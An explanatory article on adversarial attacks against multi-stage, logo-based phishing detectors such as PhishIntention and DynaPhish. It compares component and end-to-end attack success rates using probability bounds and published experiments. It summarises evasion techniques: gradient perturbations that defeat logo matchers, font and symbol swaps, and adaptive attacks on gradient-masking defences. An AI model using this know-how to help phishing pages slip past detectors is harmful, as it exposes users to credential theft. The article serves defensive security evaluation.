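# Attacking one component of a multi-stage detection pipeline versus attacking the whole pipeline

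## How a multi-stage detector works and how it is attacked

A multi-stage detector separates harmful inputs from harmless ones by running several models in sequence, with later models working on the output of earlier ones. For example, one model may find objects in a picture, another may read the lettering on them, and a simple rule may then turn these findings into a verdict. The whole chain is a *pipeline*, and each model or rule in it is a *component*. Security researchers test such a detector by deliberately altering inputs, and they can measure two success rates. The *component success rate* is the share of inputs on which an attack makes one component, tested alone, give the wrong output. The *end-to-end success rate* is the share of malicious inputs that the whole pipeline passes as benign under attack. The two rates often differ, so readers need to know which one a reported success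 rate of 90 per cent refers to.

Phishing detection is a well-documented example. A phishing page imitates a known company's web page to collect passwords or card numbers. Blocklists of reported addresses lag behind the pages that criminals put up every day, and classifiers trained on past phishing pages tend to learn accidental patterns in that data. In *Phishpedia*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran two such classifiers on newly appearing web domains for thirty days in 2020 and checked by hand the 1,000 pages that each rated most suspicious. Only 13 of one classifier's pages and 9 of the other's were real phishing pages, compared with 939 for the team's own detector.

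That detector, also named Phishpedia, is *reference-based*, meaning it keeps a list of brands with their logos and genuine web domains. A criminal who wants PayPal passwords has to make a page look like PayPal's but cannot host it on PayPal's domain. A page that looks like a listed brand's but is hosted on a different domain is therefore suspicious, even if no one has seen the page before.

### The path of one fake login page

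*Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced PhishIntention, the successor to Phishpedia. Suppose a criminal copies PayPal's login page and puts it at his own address. PhishIntention starts from the page's address, its HTML code and a screenshot.

The screenshot goes to an object detector, a neural network of the Faster R-CNN type. It proposes rectangles that may contain something of interest and gives each one a class and a confidence score. Liu and colleagues trained and tested theirs on about 9,000 annotated screenshots with five classes: logos, input fields, buttons, text labels and larger blocks. For the fake PayPal page, it should return the position and size of the logo, the email and password fields, and the login button. Two later components use this list of rectangles, so an error here affects more of the pipeline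 than an error elsewhere.

Next comes the *logo matcher*, the component that compares the logo with the reference list. It puts the cropped logo through two networks side by side. An image network (ResNetV2-50) produces a vector of numbers that captures the logo's general appearance, and the front half of a text recogniser produces another that captures the shapes of its letters. The matcher joins the two vectors end to end and passes them through further layers, written *g* here, to obtain the logo's *embedding*:

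x_logo = g([x_appearance ; x_letter shape])

The text branch was new in 2022. Phishpedia had relied on the image network alone, and it had wrongly matched a Russian company's wordmark to the Bank of Scotland's because the colours and proportions were similar. PhishIntention uses only the part of a text recogniser that extracts letter shapes, because running the complete recogniser would have taken about half a second per image.

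Two logos count as the same brand if their embeddings point in nearly the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which equals 1 for identical directions. PhishIntention compares a logo's embedding with those of 3,061 reference logos from 277 brands and accepts a match if the similarity is above 0.87. If none match, it adjusts the logo's resolution to that of the reference logos and compares again, as Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*.

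The exact threshold hardly affects detection on unaltered pages. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.83 to 0.93, and the F-score, which combines missed pages and false alarms in one number, stayed between 0.997 and 0.998. But the threshold matters a great deal to an attacker, because it determines how much a logo has to change to avoid a match. Hao, Diwan and colleagues (2024), in *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me*, set brand names in similar-looking fonts, and a similarity of about 0.86 was low enough for the altered logo to go unmatched.

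The matcher matches our unaltered fake page to PayPal. A simple rule then looks up PayPal's genuine domains and finds that the page's domain is not among them. This check contains no neural network, and small changes to the image cannot influence it directly. The criminal needs the matcher to find no brand at all, because if it picks the wrong brand from the list, the page's domain won't belong to that brand either and the rule will still find a mismatch.

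The *credential-page classifier* decides whether the page asks for login details. It is another ResNetV2-50 network that takes the screenshot and five layers of zeros and ones marking where the object detector found each class of element. With both inputs it classified 95 per cent of test pages correctly, against 89 per cent with the screenshot alone and 90 per cent with the layout alone. A much cruder rule that counts any page with an input field as a login page reached 60.8 per cent, because many harmless pages have a search box.

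Some phishing pages show only a button that leads to the login form. PhishIntention therefore looks for links and buttons that may open such a form, clicks on up to three of them, and runs the whole procedure again on the new page. Of the 29,496 phishing pages that the Phishpedia team collected, 86.1 per cent requested credentials directly and 11.2 per cent linked to a page that did.

### When each system reports phishing

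The three systems in this family share most of their parts but combine them by different rules. Phishpedia, which has the shortest rule, takes the logo with the highest confidence score, compares it with the logos of 181 brands, and reports phishing if the similarity exceeds 0.83 and the domain does not belong to the matched brand. Its object detector also finds input fields, but only to highlight them for a human analyst.

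This rule produces false alarms on ordinary sites that display another company's logo, such as a shop that lets customers sign in through Facebook. PhishIntention added the credential-page classifier mainly for that reason. In its pseudocode, the page is benign and the analysis stops if the logo matches no brand or if the domain belongs to the matched brand. If the logo matches a brand but the domain does not belong to that brand, the system reports phishing when the page asks for credentials. If the page does not ask for them, the system follows the page's links and reports phishing if a linked page meets the same conditions.

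In a two-month field study in 2021, the extra condition cut false alarms from Phishpedia's 1,033 to 139, while the number of real phishing pages found fell from 2,071 to 1,942. Of those 1,942 pages, 138 were found by following links.

Both rules treat a page with an unknown logo as harmless. This reduces false alarms, but it means the detector can miss pages that imitate a regional bank or a young company. DynaPhish, which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) presented in *Knowledge Expansion and Counterfactual Interaction for Reference-Based Phishing Detection*, closes part of this gap by adding two *fallback stages* to Phishpedia or PhishIntention. Fallback stages run only when an earlier stage finds nothing, which here means no known brand.

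DynaPhish searches for unknown brands first. It enters the page's domain and title into a search engine. If the domain is long established and appears among the top results, DynaPhish treats the page as genuine and adds its domain and logo to the reference list. This test relies on phishers having little to gain from lasting public popularity, since they usually send out their links privately and lose them within days. If the domain fails the test, Google's logo-detection service supplies a brand name for the logo. DynaPhish then searches for that name and compares the logos on the leading results with the one on the suspicious page. If it finds a match, it adds the popular site to the reference list. The ordinary rule then applies, because the suspicious page now carries a known brand's logo at the wrong address.

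If DynaPhish finds no usable pair of logo and domain, it treats the page as brandless and attempts a test login. It first uses PhishIntention's credential-page classifier to check whether the page, or a page it links to, asks for credentials. It then looks for a field whose content a genuine site could verify, such as a user name. If either is missing, DynaPhish passes the page as benign. Otherwise it submits invented credentials, up to three times in the published experiments. It reports phishing if the page accepts them and moves on, because a genuine site would reject an account that does not exist. It also reports phishing if the page redirects to another domain that shows the same logo. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a phisher could fake an error message, but they expect that victims would then grow suspicious.

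Some later descriptions change the order of these steps. Roh and colleagues (2025) write that the system reports phishing as soon as the domains differ, and otherwise goes on to the credential-page classifier. In the 2022 pseudocode, the classifier runs only *after* a brand has matched at a foreign domain, and a page without a match never reaches it. The 2025 account is closer to DynaPhish, which also checks for credentials on pages without a recognised brand. Under the original rule, an attacker's page with a recognisable PayPal logo escapes if the classifier misses the login form and the links lead nowhere suspicious. Under the later description, the mismatch between logo and domain would already have triggered a phishing report. Hao and colleagues follow the original in their summary of the logo step, in which a similarity below the threshold means that the domain check does not run and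 the page reaches the user.

### Recall, and what it depends on

*Recall*, the usual measure of what such a pipeline catches, is the share of malicious inputs that it detects. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct. When every page in a test is a phishing page under attack, the attack's end-to-end success rate is one minus recall.

Liu and colleagues measured both quantities for their 2023 system with and without the new stages, on 6,344 working copies of real phishing sites and a similar number of popular benign pages.

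| Configuration | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 99.85% | 40.98% |
| PhishIntention with search for unknown brands | 99.78% | 50.74% |
| PhishIntention with search and test login | 99.84% | 68.63% |
| Phishpedia | 99.86% | 44.80% |
| Phishpedia with search for unknown brands | 98.65% | 56.26% |
| Phishpedia with search and test login | 98.97% | 74.04% |
| Test login alone | 100.00% | 43.00% |

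PhishIntention missed more than half of the phishing pages in this experiment, even though no one attacked the detectors. A year earlier, it had reached a recall of about 0.9 while raising a false alarm on one benign page in a thousand. Much of the difference comes from the test sets. The 2022 evaluation used only phishing pages that request credentials directly, whereas the 2023 sites imitated 567 brands, 281 of which were missing from the reference list. Recall depends on the test pages as well as the detector, so a drop in recall under attack means little unless the baseline was measured on the same pages.

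*KnowPhish* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also identifies the hand-built reference list as the major limitation of these detectors. In *Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) described PhishLLM, which does not use a predefined list. In their field studies, it found six times as many previously unreported phishing pages as PhishIntention, and nearly twice as many as PhishIntention with DynaPhish.

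### Perturbations and the people who make them

A *perturbation* is a change that someone makes to an input in order to cause a wrong output. For neural networks the standard formulation, which Roh and colleagues also use, is

argmax L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δ| ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, such as a logo image, δ is the perturbation, θ is the network's learned weights, and y is the correct answer. The loss L measures how far the network's output is from y, and ε limits the size of δ. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker leaves θ fixed and adjusts δ to increase it. The attacker can do this efficiently because the same calculus that gives a gradient for the weights also gives one for the pixels. The most widely used method, projected gradient descent, changes the image in small steps that increase the loss and, after each step, trims the total change back to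 within ε.

Roh and colleagues limited their attacks on the logo matcher and the credential-page classifier to changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The quantity an attack optimises depends on the component. The team tried to produce screenshots in which the object detector would find no objects, and logos that would not resemble any of the logo matcher's references.

The bound ε is an imperfect proxy for the requirement that a person not notice the change. The font changes used by Hao and colleagues exceed any such bound because they alter the outlines of whole letters, yet the logo still means the same thing to a human reader. In their study, the 150 participants identified 59 per cent of the phishing pages with altered logos, compared with 45 per cent of those with the original logos. The altered logos made the pages somewhat easier to spot, but a large share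 still deceived people.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, he knows the model's internals, including its architecture and weights. An attacker could plausibly have this knowledge, because the code of PhishIntention is public and anyone can collect the logos of well-known brands. In a *black-box* attack, he lacks this knowledge. He may cover part of a logo and hope that this fools the detector, or he may build a substitute model, craft a perturbation that fools it, and rely on the same perturbation to fool the real target. Hao and colleagues studied this kind of transfer, assuming that the attacker knows the list of brands but cannot query the detector.

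The history of these detectors shows why it matters whether an attack is *adaptive*, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence it will face. Phishpedia and PhishIntention protect their networks by replacing the ordinary activation function max(0, x) with a step function, max(0, α·⌈x/α⌉), where α sets the height of the steps. The slope of this function is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can no longer use the gradient to work out how to change the image. In 2021 tests by Lin and colleagues, a common gradient attack cut the accuracy of the unprotected logo matcher from 93.5 per cent to zero, while the protected version stayed at 93.5 per cent. They also tried a method that estimates the hidden gradients, but it lowered accuracy by only one percentage point when all 17 layers were protected.

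Four years later, the staircase failed against new attacks that Roh and colleagues designed for it. They point out that researchers had warned as early as 2018 against defences of this type, which hide the gradient without removing the weakness. Their attacks reached component success rates between 84.1 and 95.6 per cent against PhishIntention's object detector, logo matcher and credential-page classifier, which the same staircase protects. These models had lost little or no accuracy when Liu and colleagues tested them in 2022, but those tests used attacks that were poorly suited to the defence.

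### Why test one component alone?

All the robustness figures in the preceding two paragraphs come from tests of single components. There are good reasons for working this way.

The most obvious obstacle to attacking the whole pipeline is the time it takes. Phishpedia's models need about 0.2 seconds per page. DynaPhish adds a median of 5.8 seconds before its reference list has grown, mostly spent waiting for the network. The attack by Roh and colleagues on the logo matcher takes 150 steps per logo. If each step had to run through the complete system at that speed, attacking a single page would take more than 14 minutes, and the team attacked almost 29,000 pages.

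The methods described above also depend on gradients, which exist inside a neural network but not across the steps between networks. In those steps, the pipeline keeps one rectangle and discards the rest, compares a number with 0.87, looks up a domain, clicks a button or queries a search engine. A slight change in the image either flips the outcome of such a step or leaves it unchanged, so the attacker doesn't learn which way to change the image next. Testing a component by itself avoids these breaks in the gradient.

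A test of the logo matcher on stored images is also easy to repeat, because anyone with the logos and the published weights can rerun it years later. Live phishing pages, however, typically disappear within a week. Liu and colleagues could not evaluate the whole of PhishIntention on the usual collections in 2022, because its link-following step needs pages that still respond, and many of the collected pages no longer did. Even in their field study, the system missed some pages only because they expired while waiting in a queue. To avoid this problem for DynaPhish, the team spent ten months gathering 8,328 phishing kits, the packages of scripts that criminals use to set up their sites, and got 6,344 of them to run in a safe environment.

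Finally, a component test can locate a fault. If a phishing page gets through, a developer cannot tell from the verdict "benign" alone whether the detector missed the logo, the matcher failed to recognise it or the classifier overlooked the login form. Roh and colleagues tested the credential-page classifier separately. They erased everything on a login page and gave the classifier the blank image, along with the rectangles that the object detector had found on the original. The classifier still labelled it a login page. It evidently relies heavily on where the rectangles are, which gives a developer a specific fault to repair.

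None of these reasons concerns the user the detector is supposed to protect. Hao and colleagues objected that PhishGAP, an earlier method for altering logos, had not been tested against a complete detector. Its developers had tested the altered logos on the matcher and shown them to human participants, but had never put them on a web page and run that page through the whole pipeline. A matcher that fails on nine out of ten altered logos is weak, but that failure rate doesn't show how many of the ten phishing pages would get past the whole pipeline.

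## What success against a component implies about the whole

How many of those ten pages get past the pipeline depends on what the other components do with the same pages and how the pipeline combines the components' outputs into one verdict. Elementary probability sets exact limits on what a reader can infer from component tests. The calculation depends on a condition that is easy to overlook and is missing from two common arguments about pipeline security.

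### Component, conditional and end-to-end success

A pipeline is a chain of functions. In notation close to that of Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, the raw input x passes through processing steps that produce intermediate results s₁ to s_N, and a final model turns the last of them into a label t:

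x → s₁ → s₂ → … → s_N → t

An attacker usually controls only x, the pipeline's input. Someone testing a component can place an altered input anywhere in the chain, for example by giving a logo matcher a neatly cropped logo that no object detector has processed.

Let E_k be the event that component k gives the output the attacker wants, and R_k the event that the earlier stages pass the input on to component k. The *component success rate* is P(E_k), measured with component k on its own. The *conditional success rate* is P(E_k | R_k). It covers only the inputs that reach component k, as they arrive there, such as a logo with one edge cut off. The *end-to-end success rate*, S, is the probability that the whole pipeline returns the verdict "benign".

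Even the choice of denominator can make these rates differ. When Roh and colleagues attacked the logo matcher, it failed to match 25,370 of 28,856 phishing pages, or 87.9 per cent. That total excludes 640 pages on which the object detector had found no logo, and a phishing detector that relies on logos lets those through too. Including them gives 26,010 of 29,496 pages, or 88.2 per cent. The difference is small because the object detector rarely failed. If it had missed a third of the logos, the same matcher result would have meant that 92 per cent of the pages got through.

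### Beating every stage or beating one

Under an *any-alarm rule*, the pipeline reports an input as malicious if any one stage raises an alarm, so the attacker has to beat every stage. Under an *all-agree rule*, the pipeline reports an input only if every stage finds it suspicious, so the attacker has to beat just one. For n stages, the end-to-end success rates are

any-alarm rule: S = P(E₁ and E₂ and … and E_n)

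all-agree rule: S = P(E₁ or E₂ or … or E_n)

The chain rule of probability expands the any-alarm formula into the product P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × P(E₃ | E₁ and E₂) × ..., where every factor after the first is a conditional success rate. Multiplying the components' unconditional success rates gives the same answer only if success against one stage doesn't change the chance of success against the next.

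The all-agree rule reduces false alarms, as in PhishIntention. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a similar choice for a system that combines two detectors to predict when a robot will fail. One variant predicted every failure but very often raised false alarms. A variant that required both detectors to agree still predicted 91 per cent of the failures, with a much lower rate of false alarms. The robot was not under attack, however, and each additional condition for an alarm gives an attacker one more thing to try to prevent.

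Whether defeating one component defeats the whole pipeline can depend on how the system responds to that component's output. Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023), in *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, consider a face detector followed by a matcher that identifies the person. In many surveillance systems, an attacker can avoid identification by defeating either component. Other systems raise an alarm when they find no face in the image, so the attacker needs the detector to work and the matcher to fail. A perturbation that hides the face would count as a success in a test of the detector alone, but in these systems it sets off the alarm.

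A fallback stage mixes the two rules. Suppose a main check A looks for a known brand. If A finds one, a confirmation check C runs, and if A finds nothing, a fallback F runs. Either C or F can clear the page. The attacker then succeeds if he beats both A and F, or if A works but he beats C:

S = P(A beaten) × P(F beaten | A beaten) + P(A works) × P(C beaten | A works)

For example, an attack might beat A on 880 of 1,000 pages, F on 800 of those 880, and C on 30 of the other 120. In total, 830 pages get through. Testing F on all 1,000 pages would include 120 that it never receives in use, and testing C on all of them would include 880 that it never receives.

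If one component serves as both C and F, the attacker needs to beat only that component, whatever A does. PhishIntention's credential-page classifier has both roles when *DynaPhish* runs on top of it under the decision rule published in 2022. An attacker who beats the classifier, and whose links don't lead anywhere suspicious, can leave the logo unchanged because the fallback adds nothing further to beat.

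### What two separate rates allow

Published tests often give only the success rate against each component. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, discussed in *Marginal and dependence uncertainty* (2017), give the possible range of the joint success rate based on those separate rates.

Suppose a tester runs the same 1,000 perturbed phishing pages through two checks. The first misses 880 and catches 120, and the second misses 840 and catches 160. The number of pages that evade both checks depends on how many pages both catch.

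Under the any-alarm rule, a page has to get past both checks. If the checks catch entirely different pages, they stop 120 + 160 = 280 pages and 720 get through. If the 120 pages are all among the 160, the checks stop only 160 pages and 840 get through.

Under the all-agree rule, the pipeline stops only the pages that both checks catch. That could be anywhere from 0 to 120 pages, so between 880 and 1,000 get through.

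If the checks are independent, 12 per cent of 16 per cent of the pages, or about 19, set off both. Then 739 pages get through under the any-alarm rule and 981 under the all-agree rule.

| How the two sets of caught pages overlap | Caught by both | Through, any-alarm rule | Through, all-agree rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0 | 720 | 1,000 |
| Independent | 19 | 739 | 981 |
| Correlation of 0.30 | 55 | 775 | 945 |
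| Greatest possible overlap | 120 | 840 | 880 |

Each extra page that both checks catch lets one more page through under the any-alarm rule and one fewer under the all-agree rule. The ranges of possible totals under the two rules do not overlap. Someone who knows both component success rates but not the decision rule cannot tell whether the pipeline stops 280 pages or none.

If a and b are the two component success rates, the general formulas are

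max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both beaten) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(at least one beaten) ≤ min(1, a + b)

Both ends of each range are possible, so only further data can narrow it. More components widen the range. If the attacker must beat all m components, the lower bound is the sum of the success rates against each one minus (m − 1), or zero if that is negative. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that this bound is zero whenever the average rate is at most 1 − 1/m. For example, an attack could beat each of four checks on 75 per cent of inputs, or each of ten checks on 90 per cent, without beating all of them on the same input.

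Additional joint measurements narrow the range. Bhardwaj and colleagues studied chains of software agents built on language models and calculated a guaranteed minimum for how often all four stages of a chain succeed. The minimum was 0.25 when they used the success rates of single stages and pairs, and it rose to 0.41 when they added the rates for groups of three. These bounds are unnecessary if someone has run the complete chain on the same inputs, because the successes can be counted. Their method assumes by default that nobody has, since a table of passes and failures for each stage doesn't show whether the complete chain was run.

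### Do components fail on the same inputs?

Multiplying the component success rates gives 739 pages, but this estimate is valid only if the checks are independent. Available measurements of ordinary errors suggest that they often are not. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, examined a two-stage intrusion detector that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of any attack. The correlation between the two stages' errors averaged 0.30 and ranged from about zero on one kind of attack traffic to 0.58 on another. If successes against the two phishing checks were correlated at 0.30, 775 pages would get through under the any-alarm rule and 945 under the all-agree rule.

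Bhardwaj and colleagues found a much stronger association in 18,000 trials in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same language model, both failed in 90.0 per cent of the trials in which at least one failed. Giving the second agent a different model significantly weakened the association. Using a model from a different company made no further significant difference.

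Li, by contrast, found that errors in that intrusion detector coincided because some traffic was hard to classify at both stages. Using the same model for both did not measurably increase the overlap. The studies involve different tasks, so they don't settle how much a designer gains by using different models at different stages. Li also shows that a pipeline's structure can make the stages' errors dependent even without a shared weakness. If the category chosen at the first stage determines which labels are available at the second, a mistake at the first makes a mistake at the second almost certain.

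These are errors on ordinary inputs. An attacker chooses his inputs, and under an any-alarm rule he has every reason to look for ones that defeat all the checks at once. A correlation measured without an attack therefore cannot substitute for the correlation under attack. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) uses Fréchet-style bounds for such cases, in which no assumption about dependence is defensible.

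### Both rates must come from the same perturbed inputs

The calculation with 1,000 pages assumes that each check received the *same altered pages*, not just altered versions of the same original pages. Suppose one check fails only when an attacker brightens the image, and another fails only when the attacker darkens it. Tested separately, each has a component success rate of 100 per cent. The formula would then give a joint rate of 100 per cent, even though no single image gets past both checks.

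Testing each component with its own optimised perturbation, δ₁ or δ₂, shows that each check has a weakness. Under an any-alarm rule, the attacker needs one perturbation δ that exploits both weaknesses. The lower bound of 720 pages therefore no longer applies, and the true number may be zero. The upper bound of 840 still holds for a perfect attacker under the same limits, since any δ that beats both checks also beats each one alone. Real attack methods fail to find some perturbations that would work, so a measured joint rate can occasionally exceed this bound.

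The all-agree rule is easier to evade because the attacker can use whichever of the two perturbations works on each page. If the tests used the same pages and limits, and the checks behave in the pipeline as they did alone, the range of 880 to 1,000 still holds.

The numbers in the example are close to real ones. Roh and colleagues beat the logo matcher on 87.9 per cent of pages and the credential-page classifier on 84.1 per cent, but they optimised a separate perturbation for each. If both rates had come from the same altered pages, at least 72.0 per cent of those pages would have beaten both. The team then searched for single perturbations that would defeat both components, and 67.3 per cent of 2,000 pages got past DynaPhish. The new attack also used a different sample of pages and laid the perturbation over the page differently, so the shortfall doesn't isolate the effect of targeting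 both components at once. But it shows that a lower bound calculated from separate attacks can be wrong in practice.

### "Every component is breakable, so the pipeline is breakable"

This argument starts from component tests, and the high success rates against PhishIntention's components make that starting point sound in the phishing case. But "breakable" can mean that an attack works on one input in a hundred or on nearly all of them. A single success is enough to prove that some malicious page can get through, but a claim about how *often* pages get through needs much more evidence.

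The argument also assumes that the attacker can use the component's failure. A page whose logo is matched to the wrong listed brand still fails the domain check, and a hidden face can set off an alarm. A tester has to trace a component's error to the final verdict before counting it as a success.

Another assumption is that the altered input can reach the component intact and without leaving traces that other stages can detect. Travers and colleagues tested this in 2021 on systems that identify speakers. Some attacks change the spectrogram, a record of the frequencies in a recording, immediately before it enters the model. In one of the systems, spectrograms of real sound have a mirror symmetry. These attacks broke the symmetry, so one line of code could detect all of them. An attacker who knows about the check can preserve the symmetry, but this requires a larger perturbation and more computation.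 Travers and colleagues concluded that earlier work had been too pessimistic about the models' robustness because it considered them in isolation. The joint phishing attack of 2025 supports this conclusion to some extent, because it succeeded less often than either of the component attacks it combined.

Under an any-alarm rule, one perturbation has to beat several components at once. This can be impossible, as in the brightness example, but in experiments it often isn't. Singh and colleagues used patterned eyeglass frames to attack a face detector and a face matcher together, with success rates of up to 100 per cent against both. However, their sample was only five people, and they had full knowledge of the models. The phishing result, based on 2,000 pages, is better evidence that two quite different networks can fail on the same altered input.

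If a pipeline flags an input only when every stage agrees, an attack needs to beat just one stage. Low success rates against individual stages can therefore add up. If an attack beats each of five stages on 10 per cent of inputs, between 10 and 50 per cent of inputs get through, depending on how much the stages' failures overlap.

### "Several models together are safer"

The opposite argument is that fooling several models is harder than fooling one. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) makes this argument for systems that decide by majority vote, where an attacker must fool more than half of the models. Majority voting lies between the any-alarm and all-agree rules. *ATHENA* (2020) argued for combining many weak defences, each a classifier trained on differently transformed images. No small set of transformations worked against every attack, but the defences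 in a large and varied set could compensate for one another's weaknesses.

The inference from one component to the whole pipeline depends first on the decision rule. Adding a model never makes the attacker's task easier if any one model can raise the alarm, and never makes it harder if all the models must agree to raise it.

Even under an any-alarm rule, the benefit depends on whether the models have different weaknesses. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three detectors of altered images, each named here after the first author of the work that proposed it. The Gong detector is a classifier trained to tell altered images from originals. The Metzen detector does the same using the inner layers of the image-recognition network. The Feinman detector checks whether the values in the network's last hidden layer look unusual. The researchers attacked each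 detector separately, then counted how often the resulting images also fooled the other two.

| Images made to fool | Fooled Gong | Fooled Metzen | Fooled Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Each row of this table comes from one set of altered images, so the Fréchet bounds apply. Between 39 and 43 per cent of the images made to fool the Gong detector fooled all three, as did at most 18 per cent of those made to fool the Feinman detector. By these figures, the combination stops most attacks.

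He and colleagues then attacked all three detectors together, under a rule that rejected an image if any one of them flagged it. This attack also succeeded. The average distortion, measured as the distance between the original and altered pixel values, was 0.18, about 60 per cent more than the 0.11 for the unprotected network, but the team still judged the changes to the images imperceptible. An attacker with a strict limit on distortion might have failed more often, but the experiment did not measure success under a fixed limit.

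The team's other tests gave similar results. One defence compares the network's output on an image with its output on two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one smoothed. Evading this combination took 23 per cent more distortion than evading the colour reduction alone on handwritten digits, but less on small colour photographs (0.60 against 0.95). Combining the defences is unlikely to have weakened them, so the attack on colour reduction alone had probably not found the smallest change that would work. Such measurements depend on the quality of the attack as well as on the defence.

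Later work has mostly supported the 2017 result. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a defence that combines predictions from several layers of one network, each using the image at several resolutions. Under a standard set of attacks, the network still classified 62 per cent of altered images correctly on one common benchmark and 48 per cent on a harder one. Adaptive attacks with the same limit on the perturbation reduced these figures to 11 and 14 per cent. The step that combined the predictions had hidden the gradient from the standard attacks, much as the staircase function did in the phishing detectors. A bug in the paper's first version had allowed perturbations larger than the limit, but the defence also failed in the corrected test. Since all the predictions came from one network, the result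 is weaker evidence about combinations of separately trained models.

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* says that current combinations of models fall short partly because transferable attacks can deceive several models at once. Roh and colleagues likewise write that combining models with different functions does not necessarily make a detector much more robust. In their tests, combining models did show some benefit, since the joint attack succeeded on 67.3 per cent of pages and the separate attacks on more than 84 per cent, though the samples were different. A designer who wants to claim such a benefit has to attack the combination as a whole, because attacks on its parts can make it look stronger or weaker than it is.

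Counting the models in a pipeline can also overstate how many obstacles an attacker faces. PhishIntention's logo matcher and credential-page classifier both rely on the object detector's output, so an attacker who makes the detector return nothing deprives both of input without attacking either one.

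## What phishing experiments measured

Between 2023 and 2025, three research teams measured how often attacks on logo-based phishing detectors worked. One attack evaded a logo matcher up to 95 per cent of the time but got only 5.5 per cent of pages past a whole pipeline. Another worked about as often against the whole pipeline as against the component it targeted. Component tests and pipeline tests usually differ in other ways too, so the gap between their success rates can't be attributed to the rest of the pipeline alone.

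### Altered logos with and without a web page

Lee, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking logo-based phishing website detectors with adversarial perturbations*, tested logo matchers by themselves and explicitly left out the step in which a detector finds the logo on a page. Their method, which Hao and colleagues call PhishGAP, trains a neural network to add faint noise to a logo so that a matcher no longer assigns it to any brand on its list. The team built and attacked four matchers. Two were the transformer networks ViT and Swin, and two followed Phishpedia's design, one of them with the staircase activation function. For the tests, the team collected 28,263 logo images from the 181 brands on Phishpedia's list and 2,045 logos from other companies.

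The attack succeeded if a matcher classified a listed brand's logo as unknown. Lee and colleagues compared the matchers at the threshold where each wrongly matched one unlisted logo in a thousand, or about two of the 2,045. Noise generators succeeded about 95 per cent of the time against the matcher they were trained on. The generator trained against ViT was the most effective overall, but its success rate fell to about 42 per cent against the Phishpedia-style matchers. The team also asked 30 students to rate how similar the original and altered logos were, and two thirds of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

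A year later, Hao and colleagues tested the altered logos from the 2023 study against the whole of PhishIntention. They selected the logos of 18 well-known brands and dropped any that PhishIntention did not recognise in unaltered form, which left 2,057. They placed each one on a phishing page imitating the same brand. Only 113 pages, or 5.5 per cent, passed as benign.

The fall from 95 to 5.5 per cent may not be due entirely to the pipeline, because the logos were also tested against a different matcher from the ones they were made to fool. PhishIntention's matcher has a text branch, which none of the four matchers in the 2023 study had.

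The 2023 study gives a rough idea of how much a change of matcher matters. Hao and colleagues reported that the logos' average success rate against matchers other than the intended one was between 10 and 42 per cent. A change of matcher could therefore account for 53 to 85 of the 89.5 percentage points lost, leaving 4.5 to 36.5 points for everything else. The split is less one-sided when expressed as ratios. If the success rate against the new matcher was 42 per cent, the change of matcher cut success by a factor of 2.3 and everything else cut it by a further factor of 7.6. If it was 10 per cent, the factors were 9.5 and 1.8.

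PhishIntention reports a page only if its logo matcher has found a listed brand, so the matcher must have recognised a logo on each of the 1,944 pages reported. Later checks could not have caught a page that the matcher missed. The rest of the pipeline could therefore have made the attack less effective only by changing what the matcher received, for example by cropping or resizing the logo.

Hao and colleagues write that the logos evaded PhishIntention's logo matcher but not the whole system. But neither study reports the logos' success rate against that matcher alone. Running the 2,057 images through the matcher without web pages would have separated the effect of changing the matcher from the effect of the rest of the system. If the matcher had recognised about 94 per cent of the images, the change of matcher would explain the whole fall in success rate.

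In their supplementary material, Hao and colleagues describe a smaller experiment on 160 phishing pages with altered HTML, all of which fooled a classifier that reads HTML. PhishIntention missed 27 per cent of them. The team took this as a sign of good resistance, but the figure is hard to interpret because they did not report how many of the same pages PhishIntention missed before the alteration. Changing the links in a page's code may barely affect the screenshot that PhishIntention mainly relies on, so the attack may have caused few of these misses.

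### Fonts and symbols, brand by brand

Hao and colleagues also developed their own attack, LogoMorph, and aimed it at PhishIntention's logo matcher. LogoMorph changes a logo more than the 2023 method does, replacing the lettering with a similar font and using an image generator to produce new versions of the symbol. The main experiments covered 18 brands, with one phishing page for each.

For lettering, the team first checked 2,556 fonts for each of 15 brands and counted those that scored below PhishIntention's threshold of 0.87 for similarity to the original. They then put 200 altered logos per brand on the page and ran the full detector. The two counts differ in both directions:

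| Brand | Fonts below 0.87 in the logo test | Altered pages that passed, of 200 | Average similarity on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal | 1,839 (72%) | 37 (19%) | 0.90 |
| Yahoo | 2,550 (over 99%) | 39 (20%) | 0.89 |
| LinkedIn | 2,556 (100%) | 54 (27%) | 0.88 |
| Google | 388 (15%) | 121 (61%) | 0.80 |
| eBay | 362 (14%) | 183 (92%) | 0.72 |
| Instagram | 2,532 (99%) | 199 (99%) | 0.76 |
| Bank of America | 2,088 (82%) | 200 (100%) | 0.73 |

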